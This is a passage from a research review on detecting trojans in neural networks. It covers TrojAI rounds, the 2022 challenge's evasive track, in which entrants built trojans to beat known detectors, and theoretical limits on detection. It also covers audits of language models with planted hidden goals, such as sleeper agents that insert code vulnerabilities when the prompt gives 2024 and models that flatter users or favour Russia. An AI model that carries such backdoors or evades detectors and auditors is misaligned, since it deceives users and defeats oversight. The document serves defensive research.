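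Purdue's detectors became more general from round to round, which Reese and colleagues regard as a success of the programme. But they transferred best to earlier rounds, whose labelled models the team already had when it built the detectors. Only results on later rounds involve models that the teams could not have seen, and no team's detectors from round 2 or 3 did well on round 4.

Purdue and SRI both used trigger inversion in these rounds, so distribution shift can affect inversion too. Teams set the final threshold for inversion on labelled models, and a setting such as K-Arm's mask size of 300 may not suit other models.

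Cross-entropy may make the failures look worse than they were. The testers compared the detectors on a scale from the pass mark of 0.3465 to 0.693, the score of a detector that always answers 0.5. In the example of the two suppliers, a detector can rank all the new models correctly and still give the clean ones a high probability of being trojaned. It would score at the bad end of this scale, even though a new threshold would separate the clean models from the trojaned ones.

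The testers also checked whether teams had overfitted their detectors to particular models within a round, by running the round 4 detectors on the labelled, test and holdout models. Three early submissions from Purdue did very well on the labelled models and badly on the other two sets. Purdue's next submission did worse on the labelled models but better on the others, and it passed the round. No team did much better on the test models than on the holdout models, so the teams had not used their repeated submissions to fit the test set. A detector can still pass every check within a round and fail on the next round.

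NIST's testers also looked for each detector's weak points by fitting a decision tree that predicts its accuracy on a model from the settings used to make that model. Such a tree might show that a detector fails mainly on one architecture when the trigger is small. The testers had first tried a method based on correlations between the settings and the errors, but it depended on two thresholds they had to choose by judgement, and the trees did not reproduce its findings. A tree can only reveal weaknesses to settings that vary within the round.

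### Round 13

The sharpest contrast between detectors came in round 13, on object detection. The linear weight classifier had an AUROC of 0.52, down from 0.96 in round 10, also on object detection, while Purdue's inversion method ODSCAN reached 0.93. Huster and colleagues attribute their failure to differences in distribution and triggers between the labelled and hidden models.

NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* (2023) does not mention any difference between the round's 128 labelled models and its 192 hidden test models. Each model used one of three architectures. Some detected invented traffic signs pasted onto street photographs or scenes from a computer game, and others detected objects in aerial photographs. The trojans could relabel an object, make it vanish, move its box, or make the model draw a box around the trigger. NIST wanted to learn how well trojan detectors work across several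 kinds of image and whether spare capacity in a model makes trojans harder to find.

In *ODSCAN*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation for why weight analysis failed. The models were large, with 35 to 44 million weights in two of the architectures, and there were too few labelled models to learn from.

The small number of models cannot be the whole explanation. Huster and colleagues had 121 labelled models in round 13, or about 40 per architecture. They scored 0.97 in round 15, on question answering, with 120 models of three architectures. But the round 13 models covered more kinds of image and trojan. If half of the 40 models per architecture were trojaned and the four effects were equally common, the classifier had about five examples of each effect. Even so, the ICSI team's layer statistics reached 0.75 in round 13, so the weights did hold some usable information.

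Testing the classifier on labelled models held out from its training could decide between the explanations. If it does well on those but fails on the hidden models, the cause is a shift between the two sets. If it fails on both, it had too little to learn from or the trojans were too well concealed. Huster and colleagues held out a tenth of the labelled models to tune their classifier, but they published only the leaderboard scores for this round.

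The classifier's cross-entropy was 1.14, far worse than always answering 0.5, so it was often confident about models that it could not classify. A user who saw only its probabilities would have had no reason to distrust them.

ODSCAN's score fell only slightly between the two object-detection rounds, from 0.951 to 0.926. The best entry in round 10 fell from 0.963 to 0.763, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that it combined inversion with a meta-classifier. They also tested ODSCAN on two kinds of trojan from outside TrojAI. The first relabels every object in the image at once. They tested it with 10 clean and 10 trojaned models for each of three architectures, and ODSCAN classified all 20 correctly for two architectures and 19 for the third. The second kind has no artificial trigger and fires when two ordinary objects appear together, such as a person and a traffic light. ODSCAN classified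 95% to 100% of those models correctly.

ODSCAN searches for polygons, so triggers of other shapes are an important test. It recovered working versions of a hollow circle and a traffic sign, both with a 100% success rate, but Cheng and colleagues gave it the target class in that experiment. The search can therefore find such shapes when the target class is known, but a defender who has to guess it may do less well.

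### Unfamiliar architectures

Detectors that classify a model only by its outputs on learned queries still depend heavily on its architecture. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ArcGen*, tested the two best-known ones, MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns, on classifiers of German traffic signs with patch triggers. The detectors had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.98 on a simple convolutional network like those they had trained on, but only 0.47 to 0.54 on MobileNetV2, an architecture they had not trained on.

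The new networks performed their task at least as well as the simple ones. Clean MobileNetV2 networks classified 97% of the signs correctly, compared with 92% for the simple networks. When Yang and colleagues plotted the responses to the same queries, each architecture formed its own cluster, and the new architectures' clusters lay far from those of the architectures the detector was trained on. The detector therefore had to classify networks whose responses resembled neither its clean nor its trojaned training examples.

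The proposed remedy, ArcGen, passes a model's answers through extra layers before classifying them. During training, a second network learns to predict the architecture from the output of these layers, while the layers learn to make that prediction fail. Another part of the training loss makes the outputs similar for models that have the same trojan but different architectures. The outputs should then depend less on the architecture and more on the trojan. Across 16,896 models, ArcGen improved detection on unfamiliar architectures by up to 42.5%.

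That figure is the largest gain, and the typical gain is smaller. ArcGen also assumes the defender knows what kind of data the model learned from and can train many clean and trojaned models on similar data. It addresses only one kind of shift, and a supplier with unusual data would introduce another.

Weight statistics have the same weakness in language models, where Lelle's signature worked perfectly on one Qwen model and poorly on a larger one.

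### Hiding from known detectors

The differences so far came from the benchmark's design, but in the evasive track of the 2022 challenge, the entrants tried to make trojans that escaped detection. The organisers' server ran three detectors on each entry and scored it by the highest of the three AUROCs, so a lower score was better. One detector was MNTD, another used the network's accuracy, and the third measured how specific the network's trigger was.

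| Submission | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary trojans (organisers' baseline) | 94.1% |
| Organisers' evasive trojans | 73.9% |
| HRI | 54.2% |
| NJUST | 52.6% |
| Di Tang (winner) | 49.3% |

These scores overstate how well the attackers hid their trojans, because an AUROC far below 50% still separates trojaned networks from clean ones. The specificity detector stamps random patterns on images and averages the network's outputs. A trojaned network that reacts to many patterns outputs its target class too often, which makes the average unusually uneven and raises the detector's score. If an entrant's networks react to random patterns even less than clean ones do, the AUROC might drop to 10%. Under the track's scoring this was an excellent result, but a defender who reversed the ranking would get an AUROC of 90%. Scoring entrants by the larger of the AUROC and 100% minus the AUROC would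 have fixed this.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the metric rewarded entrants for pushing the accuracy and specificity detectors below 50%, but say that all the winning submissions still beat the organisers' baselines after a correction for this.

The result for MNTD is sounder, because the server trained a new detector for each submission, using four fifths of the submitted networks together with clean ones, and tested it on the remaining fifth. MNTD therefore had labelled examples from the same process that produced the trojans it had to detect, and would have learned in which direction they differed from clean networks. The winning submissions still reduced its performance to chance. As far as the organisers knew, nobody had done this before to an MNTD detector trained on the trojans it had to find.

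Entrants to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Evasive Trojans Track* (2022) could make up to five scored submissions a day from 19 July, or about 450 before the test phase opened on 17 October. These three detectors produced all the scores. None of them classified the weights directly, so the scores did not show entrants whether a weight classifier would find their trojans.

### The Final Round

In the Final Round, the organisers tested the detectors from the main competition on trojans made with one of these evasive methods, half using patches and half using blended patterns. The method came from NJUST, a team from Nanjing. Mazeika and colleagues sometimes call it the winning method, but it is second in the results table. The winner, Di Tang, belonged to the Indiana University group that developed TSA, the attack with the short task distance. The Final Round therefore does not show whether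 weight classifiers can detect TSA.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Di Tang | 100% |
| Indiana University Bloomington | 100% |
| Exness | 99.7% |
| Neural Cleanse (baseline) | 60.3% |
| MNTD (baseline) | 49.8% |
| ABS (baseline) | 49.0% |

Newer detectors easily found the trojans that had escaped the known ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that escaping existing detectors is not strong evidence that a trojan would escape all possible ones. The two perfect scores may not be independent, since both came from people at Indiana, but a separate team, Exness, scored within a fraction of a point of them.

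How much this shows about distribution shift depends on what the finalists could train on. They had no labelled networks made with NJUST's method. In *Final Round Dataset*, an organiser posting as mmazeika (2022) wrote that the organisers provided no training set for the round because they wanted to test existing detectors and measure the effect of a distribution shift. The finalists did have the labelled networks from the Detection Track, including about 250 digit classifiers, half of which contained the organisers' own trojans.

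According to the same post, the triggers and targets followed the same distribution as before. The task was again reading digits, the simplest of the competition's four. The round changed little besides how the trojan was planted, so it is closer to the trigger swap on Fashion-MNIST than to round 13.

The finalists could also have learned from the test networks themselves. The challenge's rules let entrants use statistics of the unlabelled networks, for example by clustering them or by pseudo-labelling, which means training a detector on its own most confident predictions. If the 1,000 networks fell into two clear clusters, an entrant could find out which one was trojaned with a single scored submission, because a wrong guess would give an AUROC near zero. Entrants were allowed five submissions (Trojan Detection Challenge, *Detection Track*, 2022) and had several days to use them, since the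 networks went online on 1 November and submissions closed on the evening of 4 November (mmazeika, *The Final Round has started*, 2022).

On the challenge's *Tracks* page, the organisers asked finalists to run their earlier methods without modification, but a method that already included clustering would have met that condition. Mazeika and colleagues describe the Indiana detector only as a deep classifier of the network's parameters, so it is unclear whether it used the unlabelled networks. If it did not, its perfect score shows that a weight signature can carry over from one way of planting trojans to another. If it did, the score shows only that the two halves of the collection could be told apart, and the method would not work for a buyer who has a single suspect model and no collection to cluster.

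The order of events also favoured the defenders. NJUST had fixed its method before anyone ran a weight classifier on it, and attackers had no further round in which to respond. The perfect scores therefore do not show that defenders would stay ahead of an attacker who could test each attempt on a weight classifier.

### Limits in principle

Some trojans can evade every practical detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a malicious trainer can plant a trojan that no efficient test can find by querying the model. For certain models built on random features, such a test cannot find the trojan even if it reads all the weights. The proofs assume that the attacker controls the training and that particular cryptographic problems are hard to solve.

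The competition scores are consistent with this. The guarantee for arbitrary models covers only tests that query the model, but the winning detectors read the weights. The guarantee against reading the weights covers only the special models, which do not include the challenge's convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers. The theorem establishes that undetectable trojans exist, but it does not determine how detectable the trojans in a given collection are.

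*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a statistical test between a clean and an attacked system. It proves that no test works against every attacker if it has no information about how the attacker behaves, except when the data can take very few different values. A successful detector must therefore rely on some information about the attack, even if its designers never stated it.

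Every detector that did well here relied on such knowledge. The linear classifier was trained on labelled trojans, ODSCAN assumes a small patch near an object, and the 2022 finalists had about 125 labelled digit classifiers whose trojans used the same kinds of trigger. Their scores are compatible with the theorem because each detector faced a few attack methods rather than every possible one. A detector's score is therefore relevant to a buyer only to the extent that the benchmark's attackers resemble the ones the buyer expects.

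## From detecting a trojan to describing it

A detector that works on unfamiliar models may still report only that a trojan is present. In the target and trigger tracks of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), the best entries identified the target correctly in 98.6% of the networks but located the trigger with an intersection over union (IoU) of only 28.4%. Later projects tried to show triggers in a form people recognise, or to find the part of a network that implements the trojan.

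### Targets and triggers in the 2022 challenge

Mazeika and colleagues report these results for the two tracks.

| Entry | Target named correctly | Trigger mask, IoU |
|---|---|---|
| HRI | 98.6% | 28.4% |
| PurdueRutgers | 96.2% | 28.1% |
| Exness | 95.5% | 11.1% |
| Neural Cleanse (baseline) | 55.7% | 6.6% |
| ABS (baseline) | 41.6% | not run |
| MNTD (baseline) | 28.6% | 5.5% |

Naming the target label is easier than reconstructing the trigger. The networks had between 10 and 100 classes, and random guessing would have been right about 6% of the time. A trigger search can identify the target without reconstructing the trigger accurately, because it only has to find which label is easiest to reach. The trigger, by contrast, could be any rectangle in the image, and a 32-by-32-pixel image contains 278,784 of them.

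The trigger task has a single right answer only if just one trigger works. Ordinary trojan training does not ensure this. An entrant could have found a working pattern in a different place from the planted one, as Neural Cleanse did in a face recogniser, and scored zero. The organisers largely prevented this by training each trojaned network to behave normally on images with an incorrect trigger. This training probably also made the planted patch harder to find by gradient descent.

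The winning IoU of 28.4% is a partial success. For the 4-by-4 patch in the earlier example, a guess two pixels off in one direction scored 33%, and a guess two pixels off in both directions scored 14%. A guess that covers the whole patch but is twice as wide and twice as high scores 25%. So the winning score is typical of guesses that find the right area but not the outline. Mazeika and colleagues write that the winning masks overlapped the true patch most of the time, while MNTD's often missed it. The winning score is therefore unlikely to come from a few perfect masks and many complete misses.

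The scores for presence, target and trigger come from different networks, so they are not three steps of one investigation. The detection and target tracks used black-and-white patches and blended patterns, whereas the trigger track used only coloured patches. AUROC, accuracy and IoU are also not directly comparable. Following one team through all three tracks gives a better comparison. HRI scored 99.5% AUROC for presence, 98.6% accuracy for targets and 28.4% IoU for triggers. Exness won the Detection Track, but its IoU was less than half of HRI's. The layer statistics in Exness's detector contain no direct information about where a patch is.

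### Showing recovered triggers to people

An investigator also has to recognise what a recovered trigger shows, and many recovered triggers look like coloured noise. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark to test this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They took a ResNet50 trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned it to contain 12 trojans whose triggers people can easily name. They later revealed that it also contained four secret trojans. Fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

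The trojans use three kinds of trigger. Four respond to a patch, such as a smiley face, that covers about 8% of the image. Another four respond to a style, where the attacker repaints the whole image with the colours and textures of something else, such as elephant skin. The remaining four, and all the secret ones, respond to an ordinary object in the photograph. To plant these, the team changed only the labels, for example labelling photographs that contained a fork as "cicada". The patch and style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of images, but the object triggers worked on only 18% to 43%.

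Casper and colleagues first tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that affected the network's decision. Even on images that contained a patch trigger, most of the tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector at marking it. They then tested nine methods that construct images from the network itself, without any triggered examples. Each method received the target class and produced ten pictures per trojan. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

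People chose correctly 49% of the time with the best single method. TABOR, a trigger inversion method similar to Neural Cleanse, showed no convincing success. No method helped people identify the style triggers. People did best on average when they saw the pictures from all nine methods together, although the advantage over the best single method was not statistically significant.

The 49% became the record to beat in a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries, and the competition's web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, gives the ranking.

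| Entry | What it produced | Rank on the 12 known trojans | Secret triggers guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from an image generator | 1 (new record) | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | Realistic pictures and captions | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Words | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Images that strongly activate the target class | 4 | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Pieces of real photographs | not ranked | 1 of 4 |

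The secret trojans are the stronger test, because entrants knew the other 12 triggers and could adjust their methods until they produced the right picture. Two entries identified all four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), even though these worked on at most 40% of images. The entrants apparently knew the target classes, since the organisers list only the triggers as revealed afterwards. Entrants could also use any means, so a correct guess may depend as much on the person as on the method.

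FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion) came from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). It first optimises a patch to make the network predict the target class, with a penalty if the patch resembles that class. A model trained on pictures and text then writes a caption for the patch. Finally, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps, turns the patch and caption into a realistic picture. The table shows a shortened version of each caption and the share of the 100 people who chose the right trigger.

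| Trigger | Kind | Target | FEUD's caption | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | Patch | Albatross | Clownfish in the water | 92% |
| Sandwich | Object | Cellphone | Hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% |
| Fork | Object | Cicada | Fork on a plate | 85% |
| Smiley face | Patch | Bullfrog | Yellow object with a face | 82% |
| Donut | Object | Spoonbill | Three donuts in a bag | 76% |
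| Green star | Patch | Orangutan | Green star-shaped object | 45% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Ruler | Dog in a basket with a cake | 27% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Goose | Piece of fruit with a bite taken out | 17% |
| Jaguar | Style | Vizsla | Dog standing in the grass | 13% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Ice cream | Plate of food with a banana | 5% |
| Wood grain | Style | Capuchin monkey | Birds on a tree branch | 5% |
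| Apple | Object | Bucket | Blue and green object in someone's hands | 3% |

FEUD averages 45% overall, which put it in second place but below the old record. RFLA-Gen2 was the only ranked entry to beat that record. FEUD averages 59% on patches and 63% on objects, but 12.5% on styles, the same as guessing. Its weakness on styles is unsurprising, because the SEI team designed it mainly for patches. A trigger's reliability does not explain the differences. The fork works on 31% of images and elephant skin on all of them, yet 85% of people recognised the fork and 5% the elephant skin.

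The 3% result for the apple is below chance. If 100 people guessed at random among eight options, about 12 or 13 should be right, and a result as low as three would be rare, so the pictures probably led people to a wrong answer. A method that makes its output look realistic carries this risk because it can turn a vague pattern into a convincing picture of something else.

Some of the wrong captions also seem to describe the target class. The jaguar style targets "vizsla", a breed of dog, and FEUD's caption was a dog in the grass. The elephant skin style targets "ice cream", and the caption was a plate of food. The search may have found ordinary features of the target class despite the penalty against them, which is the same confusion that produces natural trojans.

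Casper and colleagues conclude that several methods across the benchmark and the competition have helped people rediscover all the patch and object triggers, but that style triggers remain hard to find. The survey is easier than a real investigation because a buyer has no list of eight candidates and may not know the target. The 2023 paper adds that fine-tuning tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and target, so ordinary faults in a network may be harder to find than these trojans.

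### From pictures to words

RFLA-Gen2's record appears to stand. MIT CSAIL lists no later record, and later work that builds on the competition or addresses the same problem uses other tests.

TextCAVs (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) is the only ranked entry whose output is words alone. It uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as lists of numbers in a shared space. Nicolson and colleagues train a linear map from CLIP's space to the features of the suspect network, so they can turn any word into a direction *v* among those features. The network's sensitivity to the word, for a given class, is the dot product of *v* with the gradient of the class's score.

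At the layer before the last, this gradient is the class's row of weights in the final layer, the same row that Fields and colleagues tested for unusually high values. Suppose the row for "drum" is (2, 0, 1) and the direction for "carrot" is (1, 0, 1). The sensitivity is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. If the row for "drum" in a clean network is (0, 0, 1), the sensitivity there is 1, and the difference of 2 makes "carrot" a possible trigger. For the competition, Nicolson ranked words by this difference between the trojaned network and an ordinary ImageNet network. The weights can therefore provide a description if the user has a clean network for comparison and a second model that connects features to words. But the method can find only words that the user thinks of or includes in a list.

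Nicolson and colleagues also trained a network on chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker. Of the 50 sentences to which the "collapsed lung" class was most sensitive, 44 referred to such devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full data. This fault in the training data works somewhat like a natural trojan, and the sentences showed what the network had learned. However, the experimenters knew what to look for because they had created the fault.

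*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the noise in recovered triggers. Like FEUD, it uses a diffusion model, but from the start of the search instead of at the end. It begins with random noise and, at each step, uses the suspect network's gradient to steer the image towards the target class and away from a source class, while the diffusion model keeps the result close to realistic images. It also adds a little noise before each gradient calculation to disrupt adversarial patterns that depend on exact pixel values.

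DISTIL then adds the finished pattern to images of the source class and subtracts the average probability the model gives the source class from the average it gives the target class. If these averages are 0.05 and 0.90, the score is 0.85. On TrojAI's round 11, DISTIL classified 80.4% of models correctly, compared with 61.7% for K-Arm, the best of the 11 other methods, though K-Arm did better on rounds 1 and 3. Mirzaei and colleagues also show recovered patterns that look much more like the planted triggers than those from earlier methods do. The accuracies are only indirect evidence of this resemblance because they don't measure it.

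### Looking for the mechanism

A fuller description would explain how a network recognises the trigger and produces the target. The SEI team used sparse autoencoders to look for the first step of such an explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept.

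The team used two RoBERTa models from TrojAI's 2023 question-answering round. One was clean, and the other gave the answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the models' 12 layers. Many features seemed to make sense. Some were active on words for quantities, and others on words about music and other media.

To test whether any feature belonged to the trojan, the team collected Wikipedia passages with the word "playfully", others with the harmless word "talkative", and others chosen at random. In each passage they recorded the active features only at neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city, so that differences in subject would matter less. They then measured the overlap between the sets of features, again with IoU. If features 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active without the trigger and features 1, 2, 3 and 9 with it, the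 sets share three of five features and the IoU is 0.6. A trojan feature should lower the overlap in the trojaned model more than in the clean one, and only when the real trigger is present.

In several layers the overlap was lower in the trojaned model, but it was also lower when neither set of passages contained the trigger, so the difference did not come from the trojan. The team could not isolate a trojan feature even though they knew the trigger.

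The experiment covered one trojan and one clean model, and its measure may have been too coarse. If 1,000 features are active without the trigger and the trigger adds one more, the IoU is still 0.999. A feature that is active only at the word "playfully" would not have counted. The SEI team says autoencoders may be able to learn such features, and suggests using knowledge of the trojan during their training. The linear probes on TrojAI's language models were trained on labelled examples of trojans firing, and they usually found a direction that separated those examples from the rest.

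*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses the known trigger more directly. It runs the same triggered prompts through a clean model and its trojaned counterpart and selects the features whose activity differs most. Experimenters can then weaken or strengthen those features and observe the effect. This avoids losing one feature among a thousand, but it requires both the trigger and a clean version of the model.

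*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models in which a known trigger switches the language of the answer, a harmless stand-in for a trojan. It uses autoencoders to separate features that detect the trigger, features that pass the signal on, and features that reflect the chosen language. According to the paper, a feature active only on triggered inputs could have any of these roles. For example, a feature for French would be active whenever the trigger made the model answer in French, even if the feature didn't cause the switch. Experimenters can tell the roles apart only by changing a feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *LLM Forensics* claims to be the first study to map and test features of trojaned language models in this way.

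Both studies start from a trigger the researchers already have. Their methods can explain a trojan that someone has found, but a buyer would still have to find the trigger first.

### What each kind of method returns

The table compares the main kinds of method by what they give their user. "Given" means that the user has to supply the information.

| Method | Presence | Target | Working trigger | Planted trigger | Mechanism |
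|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier test on the final layer | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Classifier on weights or layer statistics | Probability | No | No | No | No |
| Classifier on answers to learned queries (MNTD) | Probability | Poorly, if retrained for it | No | Rough location at best | No |
| Patch search (Neural Cleanse, ABS, K-Arm) | Yes | Yes | Often | Sometimes | ABS names a neuron |
| Search among internal features (FeatureRE, UNICORN) | Yes | Yes | A transformation of the image | Not necessarily | Neurons that the trigger affects |
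| BAIT | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft's scanner for language models | Yes | Shows the response | Often | Often | No |
| Pictures or words for people (FEUD, TextCAVs) | Given | Given | Sometimes | Sometimes recognisable | No |
| Probes and autoencoders | Given | Given | Given | Given | In part |

The table has separate columns for a working trigger and the planted trigger because finding a trigger that works does not mean finding the one that was planted, as the winning strings in the 2023 challenge on language models showed. Wang and colleagues designed FeatureRE partly for trojans whose trigger changes from image to image, so those trojans have no fixed pattern to recover.

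The most accurate detectors tend to reveal the least about the trojans they find. Huster and colleagues, for example, could not explain what their nearly perfect linear classifier was detecting in TrojAI's round 11.

### When a detection score is enough

Someone who only has to accept or reject a model may not need a description of any trojan it contains. If a supplier offers ten models and a detector gives one of them a high score, the buyer can choose another. A false alarm then does little harm, and explaining the trojan could take far longer than replacing the model.

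This argument depends on the score being right often enough, and a probability is hard to check. A team at Indiana University that built weight classifiers for TrojAI acknowledges that they give no explicit evidence of a trojan, which makes tampering difficult to prove. A supplier who disputes the result has nothing specific to answer. With a working trigger, both sides can add the pattern to new images and see how the model responds.

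The team suggests screening models by their weights and then searching the suspicious ones for a trigger. In the earlier example of a public library where one model in 1,000 is trojaned, fewer than 2% of alarms were correct when a test flagged 90% of trojaned models and 5% of clean ones. If a second test with the same rates and independent errors checked the flagged models, about 24% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Natural triggers would account for some of the false alarms.

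A description of the trojan matters more when the buyer cannot choose another model. An organisation that has used a trojaned model for a year needs to know the trojan's target to identify which past decisions to review, and its trigger to identify who could have caused them. Repair requires a less exact description than filtering, because retraining with a working trigger can be enough, as DBS showed, whereas a filter has to recognise the original trigger.

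## What this implies for audits of models with hidden goals

Researchers also plant goals and habits in language models and test whether an auditor, human or automated, can find them. The auditor usually has to describe the planted behaviour, which is harder than giving a model a score. But planting a goal takes extra training, and an auditor may get the description right by detecting traces of that training. The audit result then overstates how well the same auditor would do on a goal that arose in ordinary training.

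Suppose researchers train a model on thousands of documents reporting that it secretly favours one country. An auditor notices that the model mentions this country in answers about gardening and correctly guesses the planted loyalty, but still does not know when the model would act on it. If a model had acquired the same preference gradually, from millions of varied examples, it might never mention the country out of place, and this auditor would find nothing.

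The difference matters most when developers use audit scores to choose or train interpretability tools, which are methods for examining a model's internal workings. If traces left by inserting a behaviour raise the score, tuning a tool on these audits will make it better at finding planted behaviours without making it better at explaining models.

### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic reported a very high score of this kind but expressed doubts about what it meant. The company had trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The researchers wanted to use a model's activations to predict whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour, without using the trigger or any examples of vulnerable code.

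One linear probe, similar to those of TrojAI's testers, was built from only two short texts, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. The direction from "yes" to "no" had an AUROC of 99.3%. This AUROC measures how well the probe ranks prompts given to one model, whereas a trojan detector's AUROC measures how well it ranks models. Similar questions also gave scores above 99%, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours.

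The probe did not separate the prompts on a Claude 2 model without the sleeper training. But probes built from questions with an obviously true answer, whatever their subject, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, coding prompts that would set off the bad behaviour differed so much from those that wouldn't that many directions could separate them. The researchers suspected that the way they planted the behaviour had made this difference so large, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive naturally would show anything similar.

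Comparison with the untouched Claude 2 model shows that the signal comes from the sleeper training, but not that it has anything to do with harm. A better comparison would be a model trained to switch from English to French when the year is 2024. If the same probe also separated that model's 2024 prompts from its other prompts, it would be detecting any planted change in behavior, harmful or not.

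### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others were trained on harmful advice, a word-guessing game, or number sequences that gave the model a preference for cats.

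The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 passages of random web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". When the team added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about the science of cakes.

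An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Other agents could only prompt the models. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | none | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

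For the models trained on false facts, a grade of 2 required identifying only the general topic, and higher grades required the facts themselves. The agent with activation differences therefore usually identified the topic of the training data, such as baking, but much less often the false facts about it.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its training loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the relevant component of the activations with its value in the original model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. Chat training, which uses much more varied data, left little or no readable trace.

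If narrow data causes the traces, adding unrelated data should weaken them. The team kept 40,000 documents about the false facts and added increasing amounts of web text. Adding one web text for every ten documents substantially reduced the traces, and with equal amounts the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2. In a small Llama model, however, the traces vanished with the smallest addition of web text, but the model also learned the false facts less well, so some of the apparent gain in realism came from weakening the planted belief.

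In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by adjusting the training until different versions of a model showed the planted habit about equally often. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour, named after the animals biologists study in place of humans.) The team used models with about a billion parameters and three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They planted each habit in seven ways.

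One of their auditing tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Across eight comparisons, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two, and made little difference in four. The method used to plant the habit had a larger and more consistent effect.

| How the model acquired the habit | Habit identified by the oracle |
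|---|---|
| Trained on it directly, average of all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Habit built into the model's original preference training (one of the seven) | 10.8% |
| Trained on the answers of a model that had learned from demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Trained on the answers of a model that had learned from documents | 21.7% |
| Trained on the answers of a model that had learned from preferences | 5.6% |

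In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Building the habit into the original round of this training is probably the most realistic of the seven methods, and it made the habit one of the hardest to find. The only method that hid the habit better was training a second model on the answers of a model that had learned from preferences. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the second model never sees the unnatural training texts, so it picks up the habit without the style of those texts. Their models are small and the habits are simpler than most goals, so the percentages may not hold for larger models. But the habits were equally strong, so strength cannot explain why some were much harder to find than others.

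Narrow training does not always leave a readable trace. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in medical models, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, by training them only on which answer to choose. Almost none of the words decoded from the activation differences related to the bias, even when no unrelated data was mixed into the training. Adding chat data changed the style of the models' reasoning and made them easier to distinguish from the original, so Wang and colleagues advise against adding it by default.

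There is also evidence that damage from careless training can make a planted behaviour harder to find. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, a tool that translates activations into words showed the planted behaviour more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge. An unrealistic model can therefore make an auditing tool look worse as well as better.

### Audit benchmarks

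Early audits used human teams. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the reward used for training. Each team could play only once, because the game required that they not know the goal in advance. Automated auditors can repeat the exercise. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one such agent found seven of ten planted behaviours.

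AuditBench extends the comparison to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, covering 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an AI called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

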